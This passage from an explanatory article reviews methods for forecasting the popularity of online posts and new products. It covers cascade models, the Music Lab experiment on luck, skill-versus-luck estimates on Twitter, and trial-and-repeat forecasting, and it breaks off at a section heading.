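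Forecasting a YouTube video's views at day 30 from its views at day 7 meant adding 0.756 to the natural logarithm of the count, which is the same as multiplying the count by 2.13. The forecast for a video with 1,000 views at day 7 is therefore 2,130. On Digg, the multiplier from one hour to 30 days was 5.92, so the forecast for a story with 100 votes after an hour is 592.

The YouTube sample consisted of 7,146 videos from the site's list of recent uploads on one day in April 2008. The Digg sample included only stories that the site had promoted to its front page, about 7% of submissions. Szabo and Huberman measured time from promotion and excluded the 11% of these stories that stalled within about an hour. They identified the stalled stories partly from later votes, which a forecaster wouldn't have, so the published accuracy is somewhat overstated.

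Early votes also depended on the time of day. A story promoted at noon got about 400 votes in two hours, while one promoted at midnight got about 200. To correct for this, Szabo and Huberman measured time in "digg hours", each lasting as long as users took to cast 5,478 votes on promoted stories.

Forecasts of the 30-day total reached a reported 10% accuracy after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. The plotted error is the square of the percentage error, so if the 10% refers to that score, forecasts were typically off by about 32%. Forecasts worked sooner on Digg because news goes out of date, and a story's total barely changed after two days. YouTube videos kept gaining views through search and links from related videos, and their totals were still rising after a month.

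The best multiplier depends on how the forecaster scores errors. Suppose one video doubles its views after the first week and another grows tenfold. The logarithmic method multiplies both early counts by 4.5, which makes the forecasts 124% too high and 55% too low. The multiplier that minimizes squared percentage errors is only 2.3, because a higher one produces such a large percentage error on the slower video. On both sites, a multiplier chosen this way gave the lowest percentage errors.

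An early vote count also doesn't show who voted. *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010) mentions earlier work on Digg which found that stories with more early votes from fans (Digg's word for followers) tended to end up less popular. A likely reason is that niche content spreads mainly between people who already follow each other, a pattern that *Social Dynamics of Digg* (2012) notes on several sites.

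### Models in which each share triggers more

Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, take account of who shared an item and when. Each event raises the rate of further events for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks, which the models originally described. Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, built a model of this kind for tweets. In slightly simplified notation, its rate equation is

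shares per second at time t = a × [n₀g(t − t₀) + n₁g(t − t₁) + n₂g(t − t₂) + …]

Here n₀ is the number of people who follow the original poster, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the follower counts of those who reshared the post at times t₁, t₂ and so on. a is the chance that a follower reshares the post, and g describes how long resharing takes. Zhao and colleagues estimated g from 15 tweets by accounts with huge followings. g is constant for the first five minutes, and after that each doubling of the delay cuts it by 58%. By this estimate, about a fifth of reshares come within five minutes, and another fifth take more than a day.

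The branching number, B, is the average number of further shares that each share triggers directly. It equals a times the average number of followers of the people who reshare. Suppose an account with 14,000 followers posts something, and 60 people with 100 followers each reshare it. If g implies that 12,000 of the 20,000 total followers have had time to react, then a is 60/12,000 = 0.005 and B is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.

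The other 8,000 should produce 0.005 × 8,000 = 40 more shares. Those 40 trigger 20, which trigger 10, and so on, for a total of 80. With R for the shares so far and W for the followers still to react, the general formula is

final total = R + aW / (1 − B)

which gives 60 + 80 = 140 in the example.

When B is close to one, a small error in B causes a large proportional error in 1 − B. The table starts from the same 40 shares each time and shows the effect of overestimating B by 5%.

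| Branching number | Further shares expected | Forecast if B is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 84 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 727 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 16,000 |
| 0.96 | 1,000 | infinite |

If B is one or more, each round of sharing is, on average, at least as large as the one before, and the expected total is infinite. Real posts run out of new people to reach, but the formula can't be used to predict when, so SEISMIC makes no forecast while it estimates B at one or more. Chance also matters more as B approaches one. If the number of shares that each share triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the further total typically varies by 22% at a B of 0.5 and by 50% at 0.9, even when every parameter is known exactly.

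### The test on tweets

The formula assumes that a post's appeal stays constant, but most posts lose appeal as they age. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated a from the most recent half of each tweet's history. They also multiplied the predicted further shares by a correction that fell from 0.80 after ten minutes to 0.56 after an hour and 0.33 after six hours. After an hour, the correction would reduce the 80 further shares in the example to 45.

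Besides staleness, the choice of error measure also helps explain why the correction helps. One hour after posting, the uncorrected forecasts matched average outcomes almost perfectly. But Zhao and colleagues chose the correction to minimize the median percentage error, which favors forecasts of the typical tweet, and the typical tweet gets fewer retweets than the average.

The study's data covered every tweet from October 7 to November 7, 2011. The researchers kept the 166,076 that had at least 50 retweets, fitted the model to those from the first week and tested it on those from the next eight days. Ten minutes after a tweet was posted, half of the forecasts were within 25% of its retweet count two weeks later. After an hour, half were within 15%, and 95% were within 62%. The model's median error was about 30% lower than that of any rival method.

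The competing methods included Szabo and Huberman's constant multiplier and a variant of the aging-curve model. The variant was worse than the multiplier for the first two hours and better afterwards. *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) reports better forecasts than SEISMIC's from another self-exciting model.

An error of 15% makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it is a share of all retweets, including those that had already happened. The median tweet in the training data ended with 110 retweets, and 15% of that is about 17. No forecast began before the fiftieth retweet, so at most 60 of the 110 were left to predict, and 17 is more than a quarter of 60. The sample was also unusual, since most tweets never reach ten retweets.

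SEISMIC identified most hits early. Ten minutes after posting, its list of the 500 most promising tweets included 78 of the eventual top 100, and after six hours it included 93. After 15 minutes, it could make a forecast for all but 1.8% of tweets, because few posts stay in the explosive phase for long.

### Will it double?

In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) asked an easier question about photos on Facebook. They took cascades (chains of shares that each start from one post) that had reached k reshares, and predicted whether each would pass the median final size for that group. This avoided a problem that also arises with tweets, where always predicting a small total is usually right. Adding more large cascades to the sample would also have avoided it, but the sample would no longer have resembled the cascades on a real platform.

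The median final size of cascades that reach size k is about 2k. If the number of cascades of size x falls as x^(−α), this median is k × 2^(1/(α−1)), which is exactly 2k when α is 2. In the Facebook data α was 2.1, which gives 1.9k. The question is therefore roughly whether a cascade will double in size, and guessing is right half the time whatever size the cascade has reached.

The main test used 150,572 public photos from June 2013 that had at least five reshares. After five reshares, Cheng and colleagues could predict with 79.5% accuracy whether a photo would reach ten. The table shows how accurate the forecasts were with different kinds of information.

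| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of views and reshares | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and network | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and caption | 55.8% |

Forecasts based on timing alone were nearly as accurate as those based on all the measures together, and the most useful single measure was the speed of the latest reshares. The content of the photo added little, though the image analysis was basic by current standards, identifying only broad features such as food, water or overlaid text. Forecasts were right more than 80% of the time for photos from brand and celebrity pages, and slightly under 70% of the time for those from ordinary users.

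It was easier to forecast whether a photo's reshares would double when it had 25 than when it had five, even though it needed 25 more to double. But being able to predict the next doubling doesn't mean being able to identify the most popular photos at the start. Going from five reshares to about 5,000 takes ten doublings, and among cascades already known to become large, the first few reshares were less informative about which would become the largest.

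Cheng and colleagues also compared separate uploads of identical photos, which received very different numbers of reshares. Using the early records of ten uploads of the same photo, their method picked the most successful one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Early speed therefore reflects factors besides the photo's appeal, such as whether it reached the right people at the right moment. The next section covers how much of this is luck, along with forecasts made before a tweet is posted.

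### What neural networks and language models add

Since about 2017, most new methods have used neural networks that learn from the timing of shares and the network of people who made them. Researchers usually compare these methods by their average squared error on a logarithmic scale. In *AutoCas*, Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025) converted cascades of shares into sequences that a language model could process, then used the model to predict the next part of each sequence. They reported errors 56 to 86% lower than those of the best earlier method.

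That advantage disappeared in a later comparison. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoCas and twelve other methods on posts from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. AutoCas did worse in all four tests than CasDO, the strongest earlier method in the AutoCas paper. On Twitter after one hour, it only matched a small neural network that used hand-picked features such as the speed of early sharing. Chenghua Gong co-wrote both papers, so AutoCas's weaker results are unlikely to be due to a misunderstanding of the method.

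One possible reason is that the methods had to predict different quantities. Zheng and colleagues predict a post's total size, including shares already observed, while Zhu and colleagues predict only later growth. The datasets also differed.

Zhu and colleagues propose a method that combines text, images, the sharing network and other data about each post. It uses a model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Its error was 2 to 13% lower than that of the best competing method, and 15 to 29% lower than that of the small network with hand-picked features. These gains are modest. If the scores use base-2 logarithms, as the training formula does, forecasts on Twitter after one hour were typically off by a factor of 2.3 with the small network and 2.2 with the new method. On Weibo after half an hour, the factors were 3.9 and 3.2.

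Asking a language model directly for a forecast has worked less well. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on discussions from the social network Bluesky in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*. They gave language models the early replies, either alone or with four similar past examples, and also trained some models on the task. Every version did worse than a specialized neural network. Language models can still help in a supporting role. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, replacing a post's text with a language model's assessment of its prospects cut the error by about 2%.

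Waiting improved forecasts more than using a better model did. Sahu and colleagues forecast how many people would join discussions on the Reddit forum r/Futurology. Their model's error fell by 76% between the moment of posting and three hours later, although the total it was forecasting includes people who had already joined. Across all the sites, their model beat the best earlier method by an average of 5 to 17%, depending on what they were predicting. Timing was again the most useful information for predicting a discussion's final size, while the text mattered most for predicting likes.

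### Leakage and the choice of sample

Many of these studies, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, randomly divide cascades into training and test sets, so a method can learn from posts that appeared after the ones it has to forecast. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this data leakage by testing seven neural models on both random and chronological splits.

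For citations to physics papers, errors were 38 to 151% higher with the time-ordered split, and a different model was the most accurate. On Twitter, six of the seven models did as well or slightly better with the time-ordered split. On Weibo, errors ranged from 27% lower to 55% higher. Leakage could therefore plausibly explain much of the apparent accuracy on citations, but there is little sign of it on Twitter.

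The length of the records could explain the difference. The citation data span decades, over which citation habits changed, while the Twitter data cover about a month and the Weibo posts come from a single day. But the comparison reflects more than leakage, because the two splits also involve different forecasting tasks. With the random split, the models use data on every item from its launch, whereas with the time-ordered split they use data from a fixed calendar period, which mixes old and new items, to forecast the next period.

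A model's reported error can depend as much on the sample as on the model itself. *CasGCN* (2020) reports that every model's error grew as the sample was restricted to larger cascades. CasDO's error was 6.4 in the AutoCas paper, 1.9 in the random-split test by Peng and colleagues and 1.4 in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, all on data labeled "Twitter". Some of these datasets track hashtags and others track single posts, and the observation periods range from an hour to a day. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms also roughly doubles the error. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a method is better than its rivals unless all were tested on the same data and task.

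### Outside shocks and changes to the feed

No one can tell from a post's early record that someone with a huge audience is about to share it. In October 2011, a Twitter user posted a joke about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi that mentioned Justin Bieber. About half an hour later, Chevrolet's account retweeted it, which may have helped it keep spreading. SEISMIC estimated that the tweet was in its explosive phase for the first 70 minutes, so it didn't forecast the total number of retweets during that time.

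The final-size formula shows how large such a shock can be. Suppose an account with 200,000 followers shares the post from the earlier example, and each follower has the same 0.5% chance of resharing it. That would produce 1,000 direct shares and, with a branching number of 0.5, about 2,000 in total, compared with an original forecast of 140. With a branching number of 0.9, the total would be about 10,000.

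A burst of attention after a shock fades quickly if few viewers pass the item on, and lasts longer if many do. *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* describes a YouTube study by Crane and Sornette that used changes in viewing over time to separate high-quality videos from junk. The method worked both for videos that YouTube's editors had selected and for those that became popular spontaneously.

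Platforms also create shocks when they feature an item. Szabo and Huberman found more very popular items on Digg and YouTube than they would expect if forecast errors followed a bell curve. They attributed the excess to the sites' "most popular" pages, which gave successful items still more exposure. They avoided forecasting Digg's biggest shock, promotion to the front page, by starting their measurements after a story was promoted.

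A change in the recommendation algorithm affects every item at once. Suppose a platform starts showing each post to half as many followers. In the self-exciting model, this halves both the next round of shares and the branching number. A post with 40 shares due next and a branching number of 0.8 would have gained 200 more shares before the change. After it, the post has 20 shares due next and a branching number of 0.4, so it gains only 33.

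A constant multiplier fitted before the change would be wrong until the forecaster had enough new data to refit it. SEISMIC would adapt faster because it estimates each post's appeal from recent shares. But Zhao and colleagues estimate the delay curve g only once per network. They fitted it in 2011, when Twitter listed posts chronologically, and an algorithm that resurfaces old posts would change the curve's shape.

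Sharing can change within days even without a known change to the algorithm. Peng and colleagues followed product promotions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao over four days in August 2025. Average shares per product rose from 51.8 on the first day to 71.8 on the fourth, so a forecast that sharing would stay at the first day's level would have been 28% too low by the fourth.

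## How much of success is chance?

To separate luck from appeal, a researcher would have to launch the same product many times in identical markets and see whether it did equally well each time. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this on a small scale with 48 songs. Chance had a large effect on which songs became hits, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

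### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik and his co-authors built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Two experiments drew 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, so its downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. In the other eight, called worlds, visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and had about 700 participants.

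The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them by number of downloads, which made the popular ones easy to notice. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report how this change affected listening and inequality between songs. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal market shares and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads.

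| Song menu | Chance of playing the most popular song | Gini without download counts | Gini in the eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | about 20% | 0.24 | 0.28–0.42 |
| Ranked list | almost 50% | 0.19 | 0.45–0.56 |

Salganik and his co-authors defined a song's unpredictability as the average gap between its market shares in different worlds. A song with 1%, 2% and 6% of downloads in three worlds would have an unpredictability of 3.3 percentage points, the average of gaps of 1, 4 and 5. Some gap would appear even without social influence, because 700 people are a small sample. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the group without download counts into random halves, and found that the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, although a difference that large would arise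 by chance about 6% of the time.

A song's appeal still affected its success. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over eight launches largely cancels out luck, but a real band gets only one launch, so luck still affects its result.

A record company could try to predict which songs will succeed by testing them on an audience before release. In the second experiment, the group without download counts served as such a test. Forecasting each song's market share in the worlds from its share in that group cut the error by only 16%, compared with assuming that every song would do equally well. This figure overstates the role of chance, because the forecast ignores the extra inequality that social influence creates. If influence had simply multiplied every song's gap from the average share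 by the same factor, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.19 to about 0.50, the forecast would have ranked every song correctly but still cut the error by only about two-fifths.

Success in another market was even less useful for forecasting. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people, who were older on average and had somewhat different tastes. Compared with assuming equal shares, using shares from one of its worlds to forecast the second experiment's worlds reduced the error by just 2%, and forecasts in the opposite direction were 3% worse. An executive who buys the rights to a foreign hit faces a similar problem, since its success reflects both foreign tastes and luck.

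Real markets differ from Music Lab in ways that could make chance more or less important. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger where advertisers, critics and the media play a part. But Music Lab's visitors knew nothing about the bands and risked only a few minutes on a bad song, so they may have followed the crowd more readily than someone buying a car would.

### Why an accidental lead can still predict the winner

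A simple urn model shows how early popularity can be pure luck and still be a good basis for a forecast. Two identical products, A and B, start with one adopter each. Each newcomer picks an earlier adopter at random and copies that person's choice.

The chance that the first three newcomers choose in the order AAB is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders ABA and BAA have the same probability, so the chance of a two-to-one split in favor of A is 3/12 = 1/4. The chance that all three choose A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. Every possible split is equally likely, however many newcomers arrive. Before anyone has chosen, A is therefore as likely to end up with a 5% share as with 50% or 95%.

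In this model, the first ten newcomers split 8 to 2 or more unevenly 55% of the time, compared with 11% if each chose by tossing a coin.

Now suppose A has won eight of the first ten newcomers. Counting the original adopters, A leads 9 to 3. A product's expected final share in the urn always equals its current share, so the forecast for A is 9/12, or 75%. A's final share has a 95% chance of falling between 48% and 94%, and a 97% chance of exceeding 50%. An observer would be right to bet on A, even though A is no better than B and got its lead by chance.

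The effect on R² is large. With n for the number of newcomers seen so far, a forecast that final shares will equal current shares has

R² = n / (n + 2)

The products here are identical, so predictions made before launch have an R² of 0. Predictions from early adoption do much better, with an R² of 0.33 after one newcomer, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. A high R² from early data is therefore no evidence that the successful products were better.

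No amount of data from a single launch could distinguish the urn from a market in which nobody copies anyone and a fixed but unknown share s of the population prefers A. If every value of s is equally likely, the chance of the sequence A, A, B is the average of s²(1 − s), which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the same as in the urn. Every other sequence also has the same probability in both markets. The difference appears only when someone reruns the launch, because A would end with the same share again in the market without copying but could end with any share in the urn.

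*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study in which Shulman and co-authors predicted popularity on Last.fm (music), Flickr (photos), Goodreads (books) and Twitter. Almost all of their predictive power came from the speed of early spread. The review concludes that predictability depends mainly on early momentum rather than on the quality of the content. The urn shows why this doesn't settle whether quality matters for success, since good content may also spread faster at the start.

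The plain urn model leaves out differences in appeal. Mariani, Battiston and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective dynamics behind success* that these differences are needed to explain why latecomers such as Google overtake established rivals. If copying were the only force, the first to enter a market would almost always win.

Suppose the urn model also includes appeal, so that each adopter of B is r times as likely to attract the next newcomer as each adopter of A. If r is greater than 1, B will eventually overtake A from any starting point, but how long this takes depends heavily on r. If B trails by 9 to 3 and has twice A's appeal, it typically catches up when the market reaches about 54 adopters. With a 25% advantage, it takes about 1,500 adopters, and with a 10% advantage, about a million. A market with only 100,000 potential buyers would therefore typically fill up before a product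 with a 10% advantage could catch up.

### What happens after a false start?

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts tested whether songs could recover from a false popularity ranking. After letting download counts build up, they reversed the ranking in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Later visitors saw these false counts, which rose as they downloaded songs.

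For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs climbed back over time, so the reversed ranking did not last for the market as a whole. Visitors to the worlds with false rankings also downloaded fewer songs, probably because the counts led them to listen to worse music.

Other experiments suggest that a clearly better option can recover from an early disadvantage. Mariani and colleagues describe one in which appealing products overtook inferior ones that had a false early lead, and another in which groups corrected early mistakes on easy questions but not on difficult ones. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how this can happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices reduce the false lead, which makes it easier for the next people to do the same. Luck should therefore matter most among products of similar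 quality, or when buyers can't easily judge quality.

All these tests took place in artificial markets, but in 2014 van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil gave random early successes to people on four real websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, they chose 200 projects with no funding yet and donated to a random 100 of them. Healy's *success breeds success up to a point* (2014) gives the results for Kickstarter and the review site Epinions, and Time's *this is what actually predicts success* gives those for Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org.

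| Website | Random early success | Later outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | Projects that attracted another donor | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating | Further positive ratings | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | Editors who received another award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Twelve signatures | Petitions that attracted another signature | 52% | 66% |

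The researchers chose the recipients at random, so differences in quality can't explain these gaps. But the gaps are modest, and most of the effect came from the first success. Healy also describes a further Kickstarter test, in which 32% of projects without a gift attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those with one initial donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one initial donor and four could be due to chance.

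The petition result was the weakest. Boosted petitions gained 2.32 further signatures on average and the others 1.74, a gap that could have been due to chance. To settle the question, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues wrote 400 similar petitions for higher taxes to reduce inequality for *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers. Excluding people who signed more than one petition, these groups gained an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 new signatures per petition, respectively.

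Early signatures attracted more signers, but only about one extra person for every 150 signatures. In the urn model, a product with twelve times as many adopters attracts twelve times as many newcomers. Starting with 59 signatures instead of 5 brought in only 1.7 times as many new signers, so copying was far weaker than in the urn model.

The 2016 experiment tested only one part of cumulative advantage, the effect of seeing a larger number of signatures. Van de Rijt and colleagues note that a successful petition would normally also reach more people, through the site's list of popular petitions and through signers who tell their friends. They deliberately kept the initial counts too low for the petitions to appear on that list. The Music Lab results suggest that such lists matter a great deal, since the songs' success was much more unequal when the site ranked them than when it only displayed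 the counts.

### Skill and luck on Twitter

Experiments can show that chance matters, but they don't measure how much it matters on a real platform. Martin and colleagues tried to estimate this for Twitter. They use "skill" for all the stable properties of a post and its author that affect success, and "luck" for randomness unrelated to those properties. The share of success due to luck is then

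F = (average variance among items of equal skill) / (variance among all items)

Suppose two skillful posts get 8 and 12 retweets and two unskillful ones get 0 and 4. The variance within each pair is 4 and the variance among all four posts is 20, so F is 4/20 = 0.2. Someone who knew each post's skill exactly would forecast 10 for the skillful posts and 2 for the others, with an R² of 1 − F = 0.8. No prediction made in advance could do better on average, so 1 − F is the upper limit on R².

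Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues approximated it with as much information as they could collect. They began with 1.47 billion tweets from February 2015 that contained links, after removing likely spam. They kept only tweets linking to 100 popular English-language sites, which left 852 million tweets by 51 million users. For 183 million of these tweets, they had complete data on both the user and the content.

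They used random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, to predict how many retweets each tweet would get. These were the results with different kinds of information:

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's site, subject, topic and time of posting | close to 0 |
| The same, plus retweets of earlier tweets with the same link | below 0.05 |
| The user's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and account age | nearly 0.2 |
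| The user's past success added | 0.42 (all tweets), 0.48 (complete data) |

A user's past success alone, measured as the average number of retweets on up to 200 of their previous tweets, forecast a tweet's success almost as well as all the information combined. Even the match between the tweet's topic and the user's usual topics added almost nothing.

The best model accounts for 48% of the variation, but not all of that is necessarily due to merit. A user's past success depends largely on the size and loyalty of their audience. If an early lucky break helped them gain that audience, treating the 48% as merit would count that luck as skill. Content may also matter despite its weak result. Users who regularly post interesting links will have a better record, so the measure of past success already reflects some of the quality of what they post.

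In 2011, Bakshy and co-authors obtained an R² of about 0.34 on a similar task. They too found that the user's past success was by far the most useful information, and that content and other facts about the user added little. Martin and colleagues attribute their higher figures to better estimates of skill and more powerful models. The comparison is rough because the tweets came from different years and samples. The sample alone can noticeably change R², as the gap between 0.42 and 0.48 shows.

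### The simulated limits

Because more data had brought only limited gains, Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining variation was random. To see how much could plausibly be random, they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. They matched the distribution of followers and the average number of retweets in the simulation to the Twitter data.

In the simulation, each person who shares a post has one chance to pass it on to each of their contacts, with a fixed probability of success. A post's appeal is its branching number, the average number of further shares each share produces. The researchers simulated 1,000 launches for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of appeal, a total of 8 billion launches. Variation among launches with the same starting user and appeal is due to luck, because the simulation gives them identical conditions.

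When every post had the same appeal and the forecaster knew everything except how the random events would turn out, R² was about 0.93 for realistic levels of appeal. Luck played a small part because a post's reach then depended mostly on who posted it. In a more realistic version, appeal averaged 0.2 and varied between posts by about 15% of that average. R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact appeal of every post. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is probably because a wider range includes more posts of high appeal, whose outcomes are both larger and more variable.

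Martin and colleagues also simulated a forecaster who could only estimate each post's appeal. When every post had a true branching number of 0.3, R² was 0.8 with a typical estimation error of 20%, and below 0.6 with an error of 30%. Few people could judge the appeal of an unpublished post to within 30%. From these results, they conclude that the practical limit on prediction is probably close to the R² of 0.48 they achieved.

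That conclusion combines two limits on prediction. The fall from 0.93 to 0.60 comes from luck, and no forecaster could reverse it, but the fall from 0.8 to below 0.6 comes from not knowing how appealing the content is, which better measurements could reduce. If forecasts of tweets' success are poor mainly because nobody can judge appeal well, the unexplained half of the variation isn't all chance.

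### Does unexplained mean random?

An R² of 0.48 on new data shows that chance accounts for at most about half of the variation in that sample. The share could be lower, even zero, because the unexplained variation could come from facts the researchers didn't have, such as how funny a headline was or whether a follower with a huge audience happened to be online.

Past forecasts give reason for caution about attributing all unexplained variation to chance. In 2011, doing so would have put chance's share at 66%. Four years' more data and better models reduced the unexplained share to between 52% and 58%, if the samples are comparable. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that new information or better methods might improve their result, but they doubt the gain would be large, because a single piece of information did nearly as well as all of it together. That argument is reasonable, but it applies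 only to the kinds of information they tried. A measure of the headline's wit might help even if another fact about the user would not.

Martin and colleagues also infer from the calibration of the 2011 model that its errors on individual tweets come at least partly from real randomness. The model predicted individual tweets poorly, but its predictions matched actual results almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98. But a well-calibrated model can make such errors simply because it lacks information. Suppose half of all posts get 90 retweets because a celebrity shares them, and the other half get 10. A forecaster who doesn't know about the celebrity and predicts 50 for every post is exactly right on average, but someone who knows which posts the celebrity will share can predict every result.

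Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a given set of information. They divide a forecast's error into parts caused by missing or badly measured information, a badly measured outcome, a wrong model and true randomness. Researchers can reduce every part except the last, but they can't know when only randomness is left. Yan and Rahal therefore recommend describing only how predictable something is with current data and technology.

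This objection also applies to the simulations, because Martin and colleagues treated each decision to share as a random draw with a fixed probability. Real followers have reasons for sharing or ignoring a post, and a forecaster with enough data could in principle know some of them. The limit of 0.60 therefore shows how much luck there would be if people's decisions were as random as the model assumes. The model also leaves out the tight groups of mutual friends found in real networks, people's limited attention, and ideas that people adopt only after hearing them from several friends. Martin and colleagues expect their general conclusion to hold if such features were added, but not necessarily the exact figures.

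Martin and colleagues' choice of R² also affects the answer, because a few hugely popular tweets can dominate the squared errors. An error of 5,000 retweets on one tweet adds as much squared error as errors of 10 retweets on each of 250,000 tweets. A model could therefore be accurate for nearly all tweets and still have a low R², and Martin and colleagues note that other measures might give different limits.

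Music Lab provides stronger evidence of chance than a model's failed predictions do, because the songs were identical in every world and a computer assigned the visitors at random. Someone who knew every visitor's life story might have been able to work out how each world would develop, but only after learning who had landed in which world and in what order. No knowledge of the songs or of the audience as a whole could have revealed that before launch, so for a forecaster the differences between worlds were due to chance.

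Even in Music Lab, the amount of chance depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that market share was least predictable for the best songs, because some worlds gave them a far larger lead than others. The best songs' ranks were fairly predictable, while the ranks of songs with middling appeal were the hardest to predict.

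## Does a fast start tell a lasting product from a fad?

A fast start shows that many people want to try a product, but the product lasts only if enough of them keep buying or using it. In the first weeks almost every sale is a first purchase, so a fad's sales can rise as fast as a lasting product's, or faster. In the 1960s the British company Beechams launched Leaf Shampoo, a leaf-shaped sheet of soapy paper to rub on wet hair. It sold extremely well at first, but Ehrenberg and Goodhardt (2001) recall in *New brands* that customers did not buy it again because the wet paper was messy to throw away.

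### Trial and repeat

Market researchers deal with this by forecasting first purchases (trial) and later ones (repeat) separately. Fourt and Woodlock did so for groceries in 1960. Parfitt and Collins (1967), in *Use of Consumer Panels or Brand-share Prediction*, described a way to predict a new brand's market share from consumer panels, which are groups of households that record what they buy. The usual form of their method is

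long-run share = trial × repeat × relative usage

Trial is the share of the category's buyers who ever try the brand. Repeat is the brand's share of those people's later purchases in the category. Relative usage is how much of the category they buy compared with the average buyer, so it is 1 if they buy the average amount.

If 50% of buyers try a brand and then give it 10% of their purchases, its long-run share is 5%. A brand that only 30% try ends up with 12% if it gets 40% of their later purchases. If those triers also buy 50% more than the average buyer, its share is 18%.

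Early sales would rank the two brands in the wrong order. Suppose 10,000 households each buy one carton of juice a month. Half of the households that will ever try each brand do so in the first month, half of the rest in the second, and so on.

| Month | Sales, 50% trial and 10% repeat | Sales, 30% trial and 40% repeat | Total so far, 50% and 10% | Total so far, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
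| 1 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 4,000 | 2,850 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,275 | 5,000 | 4,125 |
| 4 | 750 | 1,238 | 5,750 | 5,363 |
| 5 | 625 | 1,219 | 6,375 | 6,581 |
| Long run | 500 | 1,200 | – | – |

The brand with more triers leads in monthly carton sales for two months and in total carton sales for four, but a forecaster who counts adopters instead will always see it ahead.

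### A real test market

In *The value of simple models in new product forecasting and customer-base analysis*, Fader and Hardie (2005) give the purchase records for a juice drink they call Kiwi Bubbles. The drink was available to 1,499 households in a test market before its national launch. After 24 weeks, 101 households had tried it. About a third of them (35) had bought it again, and more than half of those (20) had bought it a third time.

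For trial, Fader and Hardie suggest a continuous version of Fourt and Woodlock's model. With H for the number of households, s for the share who will ever try the product and k for the speed, it is

triers by week t = H × s × (1 − e^(−kt))

This is the Bass model without imitation. The number of new triers falls by the same proportion in each period, which makes the ceiling easy to estimate. Kiwi Bubbles had 67 triers after 12 weeks and gained another 34 in the next 12, about half as many. If the number of new triers keeps falling at that rate, the total approaches 136, or 9% of households. The same calculation from the counts at weeks 8 and 16 gives 118. The two estimates are fairly close because trial was already slowing in the early data, unlike the sales of a product on the rising part of an S-curve.

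The simple curve seems to suit groceries. In *An empirical comparison of new product trial forecasting models*, Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998) tested eight models on 19 packaged-goods datasets and found that those without an S-curve forecast trial purchases significantly better than more complex ones. One plausible reason is that a carton of juice is cheap enough to try without first finding out what other people think of it.

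Repeat buying is harder to judge from a short record because recent triers haven't had time to buy again, a problem called right-censoring. Between weeks 13 and 17, the number of Kiwi Bubbles triers jumped from 68 to 90, while repeaters rose only from 23 to 24. The share of triers who had bought again fell from 34% to 27%, which looked like a loss of appeal, but it was back at 35% by week 24. Right-censoring makes a product look worst just after a successful promotion, because many of its triers are new.

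Fader and Hardie avoid the problem by fitting separate curves for the time to the first purchase, from the first to the second, and so on. A version that also accounted for marketing came within 10% of actual sales at the end of the year. In another test, they used 12 weeks of sales at the online music store CDNOW to forecast repeat purchases by 23,570 new customers. The forecast stayed within 5% of actual sales up to week 78.

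### How soon loyalty settles

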